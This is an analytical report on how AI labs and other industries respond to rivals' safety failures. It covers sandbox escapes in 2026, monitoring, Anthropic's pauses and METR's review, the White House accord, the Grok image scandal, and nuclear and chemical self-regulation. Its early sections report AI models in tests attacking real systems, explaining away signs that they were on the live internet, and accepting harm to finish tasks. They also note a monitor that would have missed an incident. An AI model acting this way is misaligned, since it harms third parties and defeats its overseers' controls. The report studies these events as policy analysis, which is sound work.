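The April measures preceded OpenAI's disclosure, which makes them a useful comparison. Anthropic was already spending heavily on security because its models had become more capable and its staff were using more autonomous AI systems. During the freeze, it flagged more than a tenth of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for various faults. If Anthropic had first announced this work after the disclosure, without giving dates, it would have looked like a response to a rival.

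But Anthropic admits that it overlooked tests in the April effort, especially those run by contractors. The measures it added in August mostly address that gap, so the case that a rival's incident influenced their content is stronger than it was for the automated-driving companies' self-assessments.

Anthropic also says that its own incidents showed it had relied on a single layer of protection, while OpenAI's showed that the sealed test environment itself needed strengthening. A company's account of its reasons deserves some caution, but here each measure corresponds to the failure that supposedly prompted it. The August post also responds to the incident that UK AISI had reported, which involved an Anthropic model but neither Irregular nor OpenAI's test.

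Anthropic's competitors could free ride, harmlessly, on its rules for outside testers. The rules require testers to isolate tests from the internet by default, check the isolation before every test, tell the model what it may not touch, and stop the test if the model goes beyond those limits. A contractor that adopts these practices for one customer has little reason to test less carefully for others.

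The pauses disrupted Anthropic's work, which makes them more informative than a statement of concern. Anthropic stopped the cybersecurity tests it relies on before releasing a model, and stopped some training for several weeks. By the end of August, it had resumed the tests and most of the training, although some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them individually.

Anthropic has also tested some of the new protections against the old incidents. According to its later assessment, monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The company had kept its promise to expand monitoring, but one of the new monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most.

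### The flattering comparison needed correcting

In its July report, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its findings and listed four ways its own incidents differed. Anthropic said it had found them by searching proactively, and that its models had used a connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. It described the incidents as closer to operational mistakes than to misalignment, and said its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

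Anthropic's list of four differences may have been sincere, but it also helped the company stand apart from the firm that had failed first. Two of the differences later looked weaker. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that its models had been misaligned in two ways: they tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a task. It also said its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. When it reran the newest model from points partway through the test, the model usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

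Anthropic attributes the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly. Speed and completeness do conflict, because a company that waits for a complete analysis leaves its competitors uninformed for longer. But the error also favoured Anthropic. A company's early report is likely to be most useful for its facts about what happened and least reliable in explaining why its case is less serious than a competitor's.

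Anthropic publicly corrected the explanation and published the record of its most worrying test so that others could examine it. Those steps reduced the advantage it had gained from the July comparison.

### Preparing for outsiders uncovered a fourth incident

Anthropic's July search, which used an AI system to look for test runs with internet access, also missed a set of records. The company noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The records contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of its Opus 4.6 model.

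Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and a second used AI to review those. The search found the four incidents already known and no others of similar severity.

A rival's failure prompted Anthropic's search in July, which found three incidents. A fourth came to light because Anthropic was going to show its records to METR, an outside body that had not yet begun its investigation. This weakens the idea that the search was a complete check of Anthropic's conduct. When a company announces the results of its own search, outsiders can't tell from the announcement what it failed to examine.

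On 29 July, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, would examine its incident. The next day, Anthropic said it was talking to METR about a review. The announcements were too close together to show that one company copied the other, and both companies had reason to seek a credible outside opinion on their own incidents.

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two can extend it. This access makes the review a much more credible signal than an internal one would be, because a company with many more undisclosed incidents would risk METR finding them. How much the public learns depends on what METR publishes.

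### Pauses in training and calls for a slowdown

The publicly known incidents are only a small part of what companies have been investigating. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved in ways evaluators would consider problematic. These included unsuccessful attempts and deliberate tests of misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm. But their number makes it harder to attribute any new commitment to a single rival's failure, since each company had many such episodes of its own.

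OpenAI took its most dramatic measure in September, when it paused the training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This came days after further disclosures about OpenAI's own systems, including leaks of users' images and a breach of an Australian government website. OpenAI's own problems are enough to explain the pause, though Anthropic had paused some of its training earlier, which may have made the step seem more normal.

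OpenAI could also end its pause whenever it felt confident, and an outsider would not know whether that confidence was justified. Anthropic's pause was narrower but easier to describe, since it applied to particular training environments until staff had reviewed them or new monitoring was ready.

Executives also called for the whole industry to slow down. Mills attributes their September calls to the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents that followed. Anthropic had already argued on 31 August that companies should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinating their pace, and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter asking for more coordination.

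Rivals' failures probably contributed to executives' calls for an industry-wide slowdown, because each new incident made the problem look less like one company's mistake. But an executive can sincerely call for everyone to slow down without committing their own company to slow down alone. Each company fears that competitors will use the time to get ahead, so its willingness to slow down depends on what they do. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can agree to.

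AI companies also had commercial reasons to sound cautious. Shepparton News reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while racing to release more capable systems. A company in that position would want investors and regulators to think it had the risks under control. Calling for stricter rules on all companies might help persuade them without much sacrifice, though admitting to new incidents would hardly help.

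### The White House accord

On 29 September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft did not sign. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The accord asks companies that train or deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of checks. China's state broadcaster describes them in 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026):

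1. Internal controls and monitoring, including measures to stop models getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that keeps those controls working and corrects problems.
3. An independent outside body that assesses how well they work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that makes sure the company fixes every problem found.

The first layer clearly reflects what went wrong that summer. The other layers would help with many kinds of failure, and under the accord companies are also meant to watch for biological and chemical dangers, which were unrelated to the break-ins. The accord's content matches the incidents more closely than Europe's disinformation code matched the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It also includes an outside check from the start, which the American version of Responsible Care lacked for more than a decade.

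However, the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, so, like the White House commitments of 2023, it depends on companies choosing to keep it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories will meet regularly to develop common standards, so some of what they promised is still undefined.

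Without the incidents, the government would have had less reason to call the companies together at that moment, and the clause on break-ins might not exist. But four of the six signatories had disclosed incidents of their own by 29 September, so they were at least partly responding to their own failures, not only to their rivals'. Only xAI and Nvidia were strictly peer firms, and they signed at the government's invitation, as the other four did.

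Government pressure had been growing from several directions, some of it before July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to put advanced AI under federal oversight, is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. A bill like that takes more than a day to write, so its sponsor must have started before the disclosure. The bill's full title includes "Independent Evaluation", which the accord also calls for, and that fits the pre-emption motive.

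A group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). In the same week, the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to discuss its voluntary testing framework. A company could have signed the accord to stay on good terms with the government, even if it had learned nothing from its rivals' incidents.

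But pre-emption does not explain everything the companies did. Mills reports that executives asked for stronger federal and international rules, which makes it harder to see the accord simply as an attempt to keep legislators away. A company could, however, want a law that binds its competitors and still prefer a voluntary accord to a strict law.

The accord was a joint commitment organised by a government, so it resembles the Christchurch promises more than Anthropic's search. Six companies signed the same text, including the one whose disclosure had started the sequence and one that had kept quiet until a newspaper asked. A signature therefore does not show whether a company had already searched its records or opened them to outsiders.

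## When does a rival's failure produce no commitment, or a weaker one?

Most of Uber's competitors kept testing after the 2018 crash, and few of them promised anything new that year. People rarely notice when companies make no promises, so rivals' failures can look more influential than they are. Competition has sometimes led companies to loosen a safety commitment they had already made.

### Counting the failures that led to nothing

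A researcher who collects safety commitments and then looks for earlier accidents will find one before almost every commitment. If an industry has six serious failures a year, at random times, the chance of at least one in any three-month period is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78 percent. That share of commitments would come within three months after a failure even if companies chose their announcement dates at random. With twelve failures a year, the share would be 95 percent.

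Researchers can avoid this problem by listing every failure above a fixed level of severity, then recording what each competitor did over a set period, including when it did nothing. Barnett and King chose their chemical accidents in roughly this way, although they measured share prices rather than commitments.

Suppose the list contains 20 failures, with five competitors for each, and competitors made a new commitment in 12 of the 100 cases. A study that began with those 12 commitments would leave out the other 88 cases. Companies also make commitments when no competitor has failed. If they did so in 10 percent of similar periods, the failures would account for only about two of the 12, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

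A company's silence is also hard to interpret correctly. Ford, GM and Toyota's consortium published its standards for test drivers 20 months after the Uber crash, so a study that stopped counting after a year would miss them. A company that says nothing may have quietly repaired a fault, or may already have had the protection its competitor lacked. That last possibility matters in the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

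### The Grok images

Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). Within weeks, people were using Grok to undress women in photographs, and the results appeared publicly on X. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41 percent, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the total at just over 3 million, including images of men and children.

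X responded to its own failure by promising strong action on 3 January 2026. Six days later it limited the feature to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced further restrictions, including blocks in places where such images are illegal, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026).

Competitors do not appear to have made any joint promise in response. CNET's *OpenAI and Google Take Steps to Avoid Abusive AI Imagery* (2026) reported in late February that both companies had tightened their safeguards. But OpenAI's most specific step was to fix a flaw in its own product, after a cybersecurity firm reported that users could trick ChatGPT into making intimate images. The scandal may have made that fix more urgent.

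Several competitors had also made relevant promises long before. In September 2024, the White House (2024) announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and two other companies would test their models for this kind of abuse and, where appropriate, remove nude images from training data. Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025) includes reports from eight companies, among them Google and Meta but not xAI, on a separate set of child-safety principles. A company that had already made such a promise had less to add in 2026, so its silence did not necessarily mean it was indifferent.

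Tests gave competitors some grounds for blaming the scandal on xAI. In Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reporters gave Grok a second batch of 43 prompts, and it produced sexualised images for 29 of them. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

However, WIRED had reported that people were exchanging tips for getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put women in bikinis. The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot that refuses a plain request may still comply with a disguised one. Eight senators treated the problem as a shared one. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) asked Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, Snap, Reddit and X to describe their safeguards by 29 January. But a reply to senators is not a public promise, and a company could simply describe what it already did.

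Later tests suggest that Google had more to fix than some of its competitors. In June, WIRED found that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked its requests, while Gemini refused one and fulfilled another. Google declined to comment, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

The scandal may have had its clearest effect on a product that OpenAI never released. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) recounts that the company delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that Grok's images had alarmed OpenAI's investors.

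OpenAI had other reasons to halt Adult Mode. Its advisers on users' well-being had unanimously opposed the feature, and its age checks mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. At that rate, the checks could have let in 12 million of its 100 million weekly users under 18. OpenAI put the feature on hold without promising never to release it. A study that counted only public commitments would therefore record no response from OpenAI, even if the scandal had changed what the company sold.

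### A clause for careless competitors

A competitor's carelessness can also give a company a reason to lower its own standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for testing whether models could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and for deciding what safeguards they need. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

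OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for changing its safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI said the last condition was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

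The clause relies on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a product adds beyond what would happen without it. If criminals can already get dangerous instructions from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to provide them.

The condition about staying ahead of the competitor would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 50 percent, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60 percent and still be more protective. The judgement about overall risk would prevent this, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself. It could also go out of date, because if the competitor repaired its model a month later, OpenAI's would become the easier one to misuse.

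Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause in particular. Critics might equally have objected to another passage, in which OpenAI lists the risk from other companies' models among the things its safety advisers consider when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. That passage does not include the conditions about announcing a change and staying ahead of the competitor.

The clause covers only biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own development, so the Grok scandal could not have triggered it. A competitor can trigger it just by releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, even if the model has not yet caused an accident or been misused.

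### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy it uses to manage catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

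The main reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for careless competitors rather than responding to a particular failure.

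Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the protections it might need later were more than any single company could achieve alone, and it cited a RAND report that called the highest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

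The revision also added some obligations. Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. It also set public safety goals and said it would grade its own progress toward them, but it said they were not "hard commitments".

An appendix sets out how competitors' behaviour affects what Anthropic promises about its most capable models. The appendix does not cover the case in the last row of the table.

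| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, while its lead lasts |
| All competitors with similar models have strong protections | To delay until it matches them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak protections | No specific promise to delay |

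The second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one careless company with a comparable model releases Anthropic from it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still listed the appendix. That version is dated 8 July, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

Some people objected to Anthropic changing the policy at all. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by someone who helped design the original policy, replies that readers should judge each change on its merits. The writer would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if every later change were going to count as a failure. The essay also argues that people who fear criticism for admitting mistakes will be reluctant to correct policies that are not working.

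This is a good defence of replacing tests that turned out to be ambiguous, but a weaker defence of dropping the promise to pause. Such a promise is most useful when keeping it would hurt the company, most predictably by making it fall behind competitors. If a company can withdraw the promise when that is about to happen, a careless company could make the same promise with little risk. Still, Anthropic changed its policy openly and gave its reasons. Outsiders learned more from that than they would have if it had kept the old wording and quietly ignored it.

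OpenAI had introduced its clause ten months earlier. That may have made Anthropic's revision look less unusual, but Anthropic did not cite it as a reason. Anthropic did say that its original policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If companies copy a competitor's stricter policy without an accident to prompt them, they may copy a looser one too.

### Leaving promises in social media

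Twitter left the European Union's disinformation code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. No other large platform had left before it, so Twitter was not following a competitor's example. Musk had already cut much of the content moderation staff.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok did not immediately follow Twitter out of the code. The Digital Services Act would apply to the largest platforms from that August, and taking part in the code could help them show that they were dealing with disinformation. Twitter would face the same law even outside the code.

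A competitor's example mattered more in January 2025, when Meta said it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. Meta had started the programme in December 2016, after criticism of false stories on Facebook during that year's presidential election. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta would instead let users write corrections, as X already did. X had shown that the system could run on a large platform and had been the first to face criticism for it, which made the change easier for Meta.

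But Zuckerberg also cited the recent election, and Donald Trump, who had long accused Facebook of censorship, was two weeks from returning to office. Meta kept its fact-checkers outside the United States at the time. X's example alone does not explain this difference, because Meta could have copied X in Europe as well. Differences in law and political pressure explain it better.

### When competitors stay silent or loosen their promises

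These cases suggest four conditions that make companies more likely to stay silent or loosen their commitments after a rival's failure, but the conditions are only hypotheses. The cases are few, and they are well known because something notable happened in them, which introduces its own selection bias.

The first condition is that outsiders blame a single firm. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Grok scandal, attorneys general from 35 states addressed their demands to xAI, and a European Commission spokesman complained that Grok had produced such material before. Virginia's lawsuit later accused Musk's companies of having "stripped out industry-standard safeguards", which makes competitors the standard for judging xAI. Those competitors have little reputation to repair and may even gain customers, as some close competitors do after financial scandals.

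A company may also make a weaker commitment, or none, when its technology differs from its rival's, because it can argue that the same failure could not happen to it, as Waymo did after the Uber crash. But similarity does not guarantee a commitment. Google+ had nearly the same fault as Facebook, which allegedly gave Google a reason to keep quiet.

Companies may also promise less when they expect no law. Meta's decision to end fact-checking only in the United States fits this explanation, but the Grok case fits less well. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* described the possible European fine, up to 6 percent of X's annual revenue, as a warning to other companies whose image generators could produce similar material. Competitors still made no joint promise, perhaps because they thought their existing safeguards would satisfy regulators.

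The fourth condition is that a company could gain or lose a large share of the market. This fits Anthropic's revision best, since the company said it feared falling behind. Yet five months later it paused its cybersecurity tests and some of its training, even though its competitors were close. OpenAI also gave up a product that might have attracted paying users. Both of Anthropic's pauses were temporary, whereas its original promise could have required it to stop for as long as the protections were missing. Competition may therefore discourage open-ended promises more than it discourages short interruptions.

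## Which commitments were kept, and what made the difference?

The American nuclear industry offers the clearest case of a kept commitment. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors agreed to inspect one another's plants, and they were still doing so decades later. Elsewhere the record is weaker. Expelling bad members, close government supervision and pressure from customers seem to have helped companies keep their commitments, while outside audits have had mixed results.

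### Inspection by other companies

The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident. A presidential commission had influenced the decision, but no law required it. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his counterparts that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The main history of the institute, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this remark.

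Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* why the executives' fear was realistic. Electricity can come from other fuels, so a country can close every reactor after one accident. Governments considered the financial industry too important to shut down, so a bank had less to fear from another bank's recklessness.

The electricity companies also had less to lose by cooperating than most companies in this comparison. Many were regional monopolies whose prices the government set, so they could share safety information without helping a rival win their customers.

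About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant. The team includes reactor operators and other specialists from different companies. They examine maintenance and training, watch the staff do simulator exercises, and compare the plant with standards that the institute and its members wrote together. The standards often go beyond what the law requires. By 2010, the institute had carried out more than 1,200 of these inspections.

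According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), each plant gets a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The institute gives the grade privately to the company's chief executive, but once a year it shows all the chief executives how every company did. One of them, who called this "management by embarrassment", told Rees that the best get praise and a plaque, while those with fours and fives sit through a frank discussion of their problems.

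The public does not see the grades. At first, the institute sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found that the inspectors were "pulling their punches" because chief executives worried about what might happen if the reports were blunt. The institute then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later became the institute's chief executive, said discussions became more candid. The secrecy probably made inspections more useful to the companies, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the institute is strict enough.

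Companies face pressure over insurance as well as embarrassment. In a presentation on why the institute works, Ellis also listed insurance rates. Companies that belong to the industry's joint insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, have authorised it to read their inspection reports, which it checks for problems that could affect whether it can insure them. If the institute suspended a company, the company could have trouble getting insurance and therefore running its reactors.

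As of 2007, the institute had never suspended anyone. The American chemical association had never expelled anyone either, but its members could stay in business without it.

The institute's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which owned the Peach Bottom plant. Inspectors repeatedly found that managers did not enforce standards and that headquarters did not support the changes the plant needed. The institute's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met him privately, but inspectors later still found many problems. An industry panel then criticised senior management so harshly that the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes, and safety improved.

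The institute had help from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, which had ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The shutdown gave the plant's owner a strong reason to listen to its critics.

The NRC licenses and inspects the plants whatever the institute does. If the institute learns of a defect that the law requires a company to report, it must make sure the NRC knows. Critics worried that the regulator was relying on the industry instead of supervising it. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), a campaign group's report, took its title from a senior NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself. But in 1991 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using the institute's evaluations in place of its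 own inspections. It did find that the NRC had sometimes decided against issuing a safety notice because the institute had already warned the industry.

### How much safer did reactors become?

The institute's own figures show a large improvement.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | None at most plants |
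| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | One-seventh of the 1980s level |
| Rate of industrial accidents among staff | High | One-seventh of the 1980s level |

These figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the institute. Every company that ran a reactor joined, so members cannot be compared with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. The NRC also changed its oversight after Three Mile Island, and Taylor and Wolak attribute part of the improvement to that change.

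They also describe commercial reasons for the improvement. Mergers and management contracts cut the number of reactor operators from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, and those that remained were more experienced. Some state regulators began to reward companies for keeping reactors running, and electricity markets later did the same. Unplanned shutdowns reduce sales, so a company would want fewer of them even if it didn't care about its reputation. The first two rows of the table are therefore weaker evidence of a kept safety promise than the last two.

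Research that Taylor and Wolak cite found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. This pattern is consistent with the institute having concentrated on the weakest plants, but the NRC had reason to do the same, and those plants also had the most room to improve.

The inspections did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which INPO had been inspecting for two decades, found that corrosion had badly damaged the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO called this a "defining moment" for the industry and blamed it partly on a weak safety culture at the plant.

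After one company's failure, the institute recommended that every plant discuss the case with its managers, assess its own attitude to safety, and resolve any abnormal readings it could not easily explain. Every American plant carried out the recommendations, according to the institute, and the institute's inspectors reviewed what each had done. After the Uber crash, by contrast, each automated-driving company decided for itself whether to check for the same faults, and most did not say what they had checked.

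The institute's reputation spread to other industries. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the co-chairman of the White House commission on the disaster said the panel might recommend a similar body for oil companies. But Claims Journal (2010) reported that the body would supplement strong federal regulation.

That condition is now in some doubt for nuclear power. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence. Participants in the discussion it summarises thought the institute could speak up publicly for a strong regulator. If the NRC did become weaker, the following years would give better evidence of how much the institute can do without a strong regulator.

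### Who joins when nobody is expelled

Expelling members can protect a scheme from adverse selection. Suppose a safety badge is worth 4 to a company with a good record and 10 to a company with a bad one, because the bad company has more to hide. Membership costs each company 1, and meeting the scheme's standards costs the good company 2 and the bad company 15.

If nobody checks, the bad company joins, ignores the standards and gains 9, while the good company gains only 1 if it keeps its word. If the scheme expels companies that break the rules, the bad company would have to spend 16 for a badge worth 10, so it stays out. The public then has more reason to trust the badge, which should make it more valuable to the good company.

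Lenox describes a 2003 study in which he and Nash compared four trade-association schemes, covering more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting companies were more likely to join at least one scheme, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The schemes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox presents the idea that expulsion made the difference as speculation. With only four schemes, other differences between the industries could also explain the pattern.

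Trade associations can expel members that don't comply. The association of American chemical distributors, the companies that store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, launched its own code in 1991 and suspended several members that missed the first deadline for progress reports. They then submitted their reports and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside checker. After it made on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine more for refusing them.

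The association did not name the companies it expelled. By April 2000, auditors had asked only three of more than 120 companies to correct their systems and pay for another audit. Either most members had sound systems or the audits were not very demanding. The audits checked whether a company had the required procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

According to Nash, the distributors were stricter than the manufacturers because the manufacturers whose goods they handled put pressure on them. Responsible Care required its members to check how distributors treated their chemicals, and distributors were tired of a different inspection for each manufacturer. A common audit solved that problem. A group of 18 manufacturers also paid for a tougher inspection of distributors that handled especially dangerous chemicals. That inspection covered, for example, how workers actually unloaded a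 truck as well as the written instructions.

A distributor that failed could lose business. Nash suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the firms they trade with.

### Did outside audits prevent accidents?

Responsible Care had a credibility problem before it required independent audits. In 1992, a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise six years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

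Regulations had also come to cover most of what Responsible Care required. By 2002, only 25 percent of its requirements went beyond them, compared with 87 percent in 1988, according to Quality Digest. That year, the American association decided to require outside certification, which members had to obtain between 2005 and 2007 and renew every three years.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, tested whether the new audits reduced accidents. They followed 1,460 American chemical plants from 1995 to 2010, 445 of which belonged to members. They took the change in the accident rate at members' plants after 2005 and subtracted the change at other plants over the same years, which removes the effect of anything that altered safety across the whole industry, such as a new regulation.

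| Plants | Accidents a year, 1995–2004 | Accidents a year, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Non-members | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues found no significant effect after adjusting for differences between plants and years. The result was the same when they allowed for the possibility that safer or more dangerous companies had chosen to join. Their later journal article, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a smaller sample of 1,136 plants and again found no significant effect.

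The audits may still have prevented some accidents. The 2014 estimate was an increase of 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a plausible range from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members averaged 0.81, so the audits could have prevented about half of their accidents without the study detecting it. Serious accidents are so rare that the estimate is very uncertain even with 16 years of data from more than a thousand plants.

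Li and colleagues did find that accidents fell after federal workplace-safety inspections and fines. A fine of average size, about $10,800, was followed by 0.37 fewer accidents per 100 plants the next year, roughly half the overall rate. But officials often inspect a plant because it has just had an accident. A plant that has one accident in 15 years will probably have none the year after, whether or not it is fined. Since the method compares each plant with its own average, the estimated effect of a fine would include some of the drop that would have happened anyway.

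The audits may have reduced pollution more than accidents. Li and colleagues cite a study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members' emissions fell relative to those of other chemical plants after certification began. Companies had less reason of their own to cut emissions than to prevent accidents, so the audits may have made more difference to emissions.

What auditors check also matters. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* describes the audits as confirming that companies have put its requirements into practice, which doesn't necessarily mean their plants are safe.

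### Watched but not threatened

Short and Toffel found that firms with poor legal records were the least likely to follow through on their promises. They also studied when other firms did follow through, by examining American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some plants had committed to looking for their own violations and reporting them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which offered lower penalties in return. Short and Toffel checked whether these plants obeyed the law better afterwards.

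Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

The two results are compatible because, although surveillance and threats both put pressure on a company, a threat may end as soon as the company signs. Surveillance continues after the promise and can reveal whether the company is keeping it. A manager who signs to avoid a penalty has achieved that aim by signing, while one who signs because the plant needs better procedures still has a reason to introduce them.

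Differences between the plants could also explain some of the second result, because regulators are more likely to threaten plants they already suspect. The plants Short and Toffel studied also promised mainly to find and report breaches of existing law, whereas most promises made after a rival's accident go beyond what the law requires.

Short and Toffel's finding still matters for these promises, because companies often make them when legislators are angry and a new law looks likely. The European Commission, for example, threatened to regulate if the disinformation code's results were unsatisfactory. If the finding applies here, companies under such pressure sign more promises but keep them less reliably. A promise made in the weeks after a disaster would then be less likely to be kept than the same promise made in a quiet year, unless someone keeps monitoring the company.

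The nuclear industry made its promise under an extreme threat and kept it anyway. But the threat continued after the companies founded the institute, because another accident could have closed their plants at any time. Federal inspectors also stayed, so for as long as it ran reactors, the industry had the close supervision that Short and Toffel found helpful.

### The 2023 AI promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. No accident at a competitor had prompted the commitments, so they give some idea of how well AI companies keep promises made without that pressure. But the government had asked for them, so they do not show what companies would have promised on their own.

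*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller requirements, using the original wording. For example, one required a company to have outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and another required a programme to detect employees who might steal or leak a model. A company scored 1 on each requirement that its own public documents showed it had met, and 0 on the rest.

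The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers set during training that a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50 percent.

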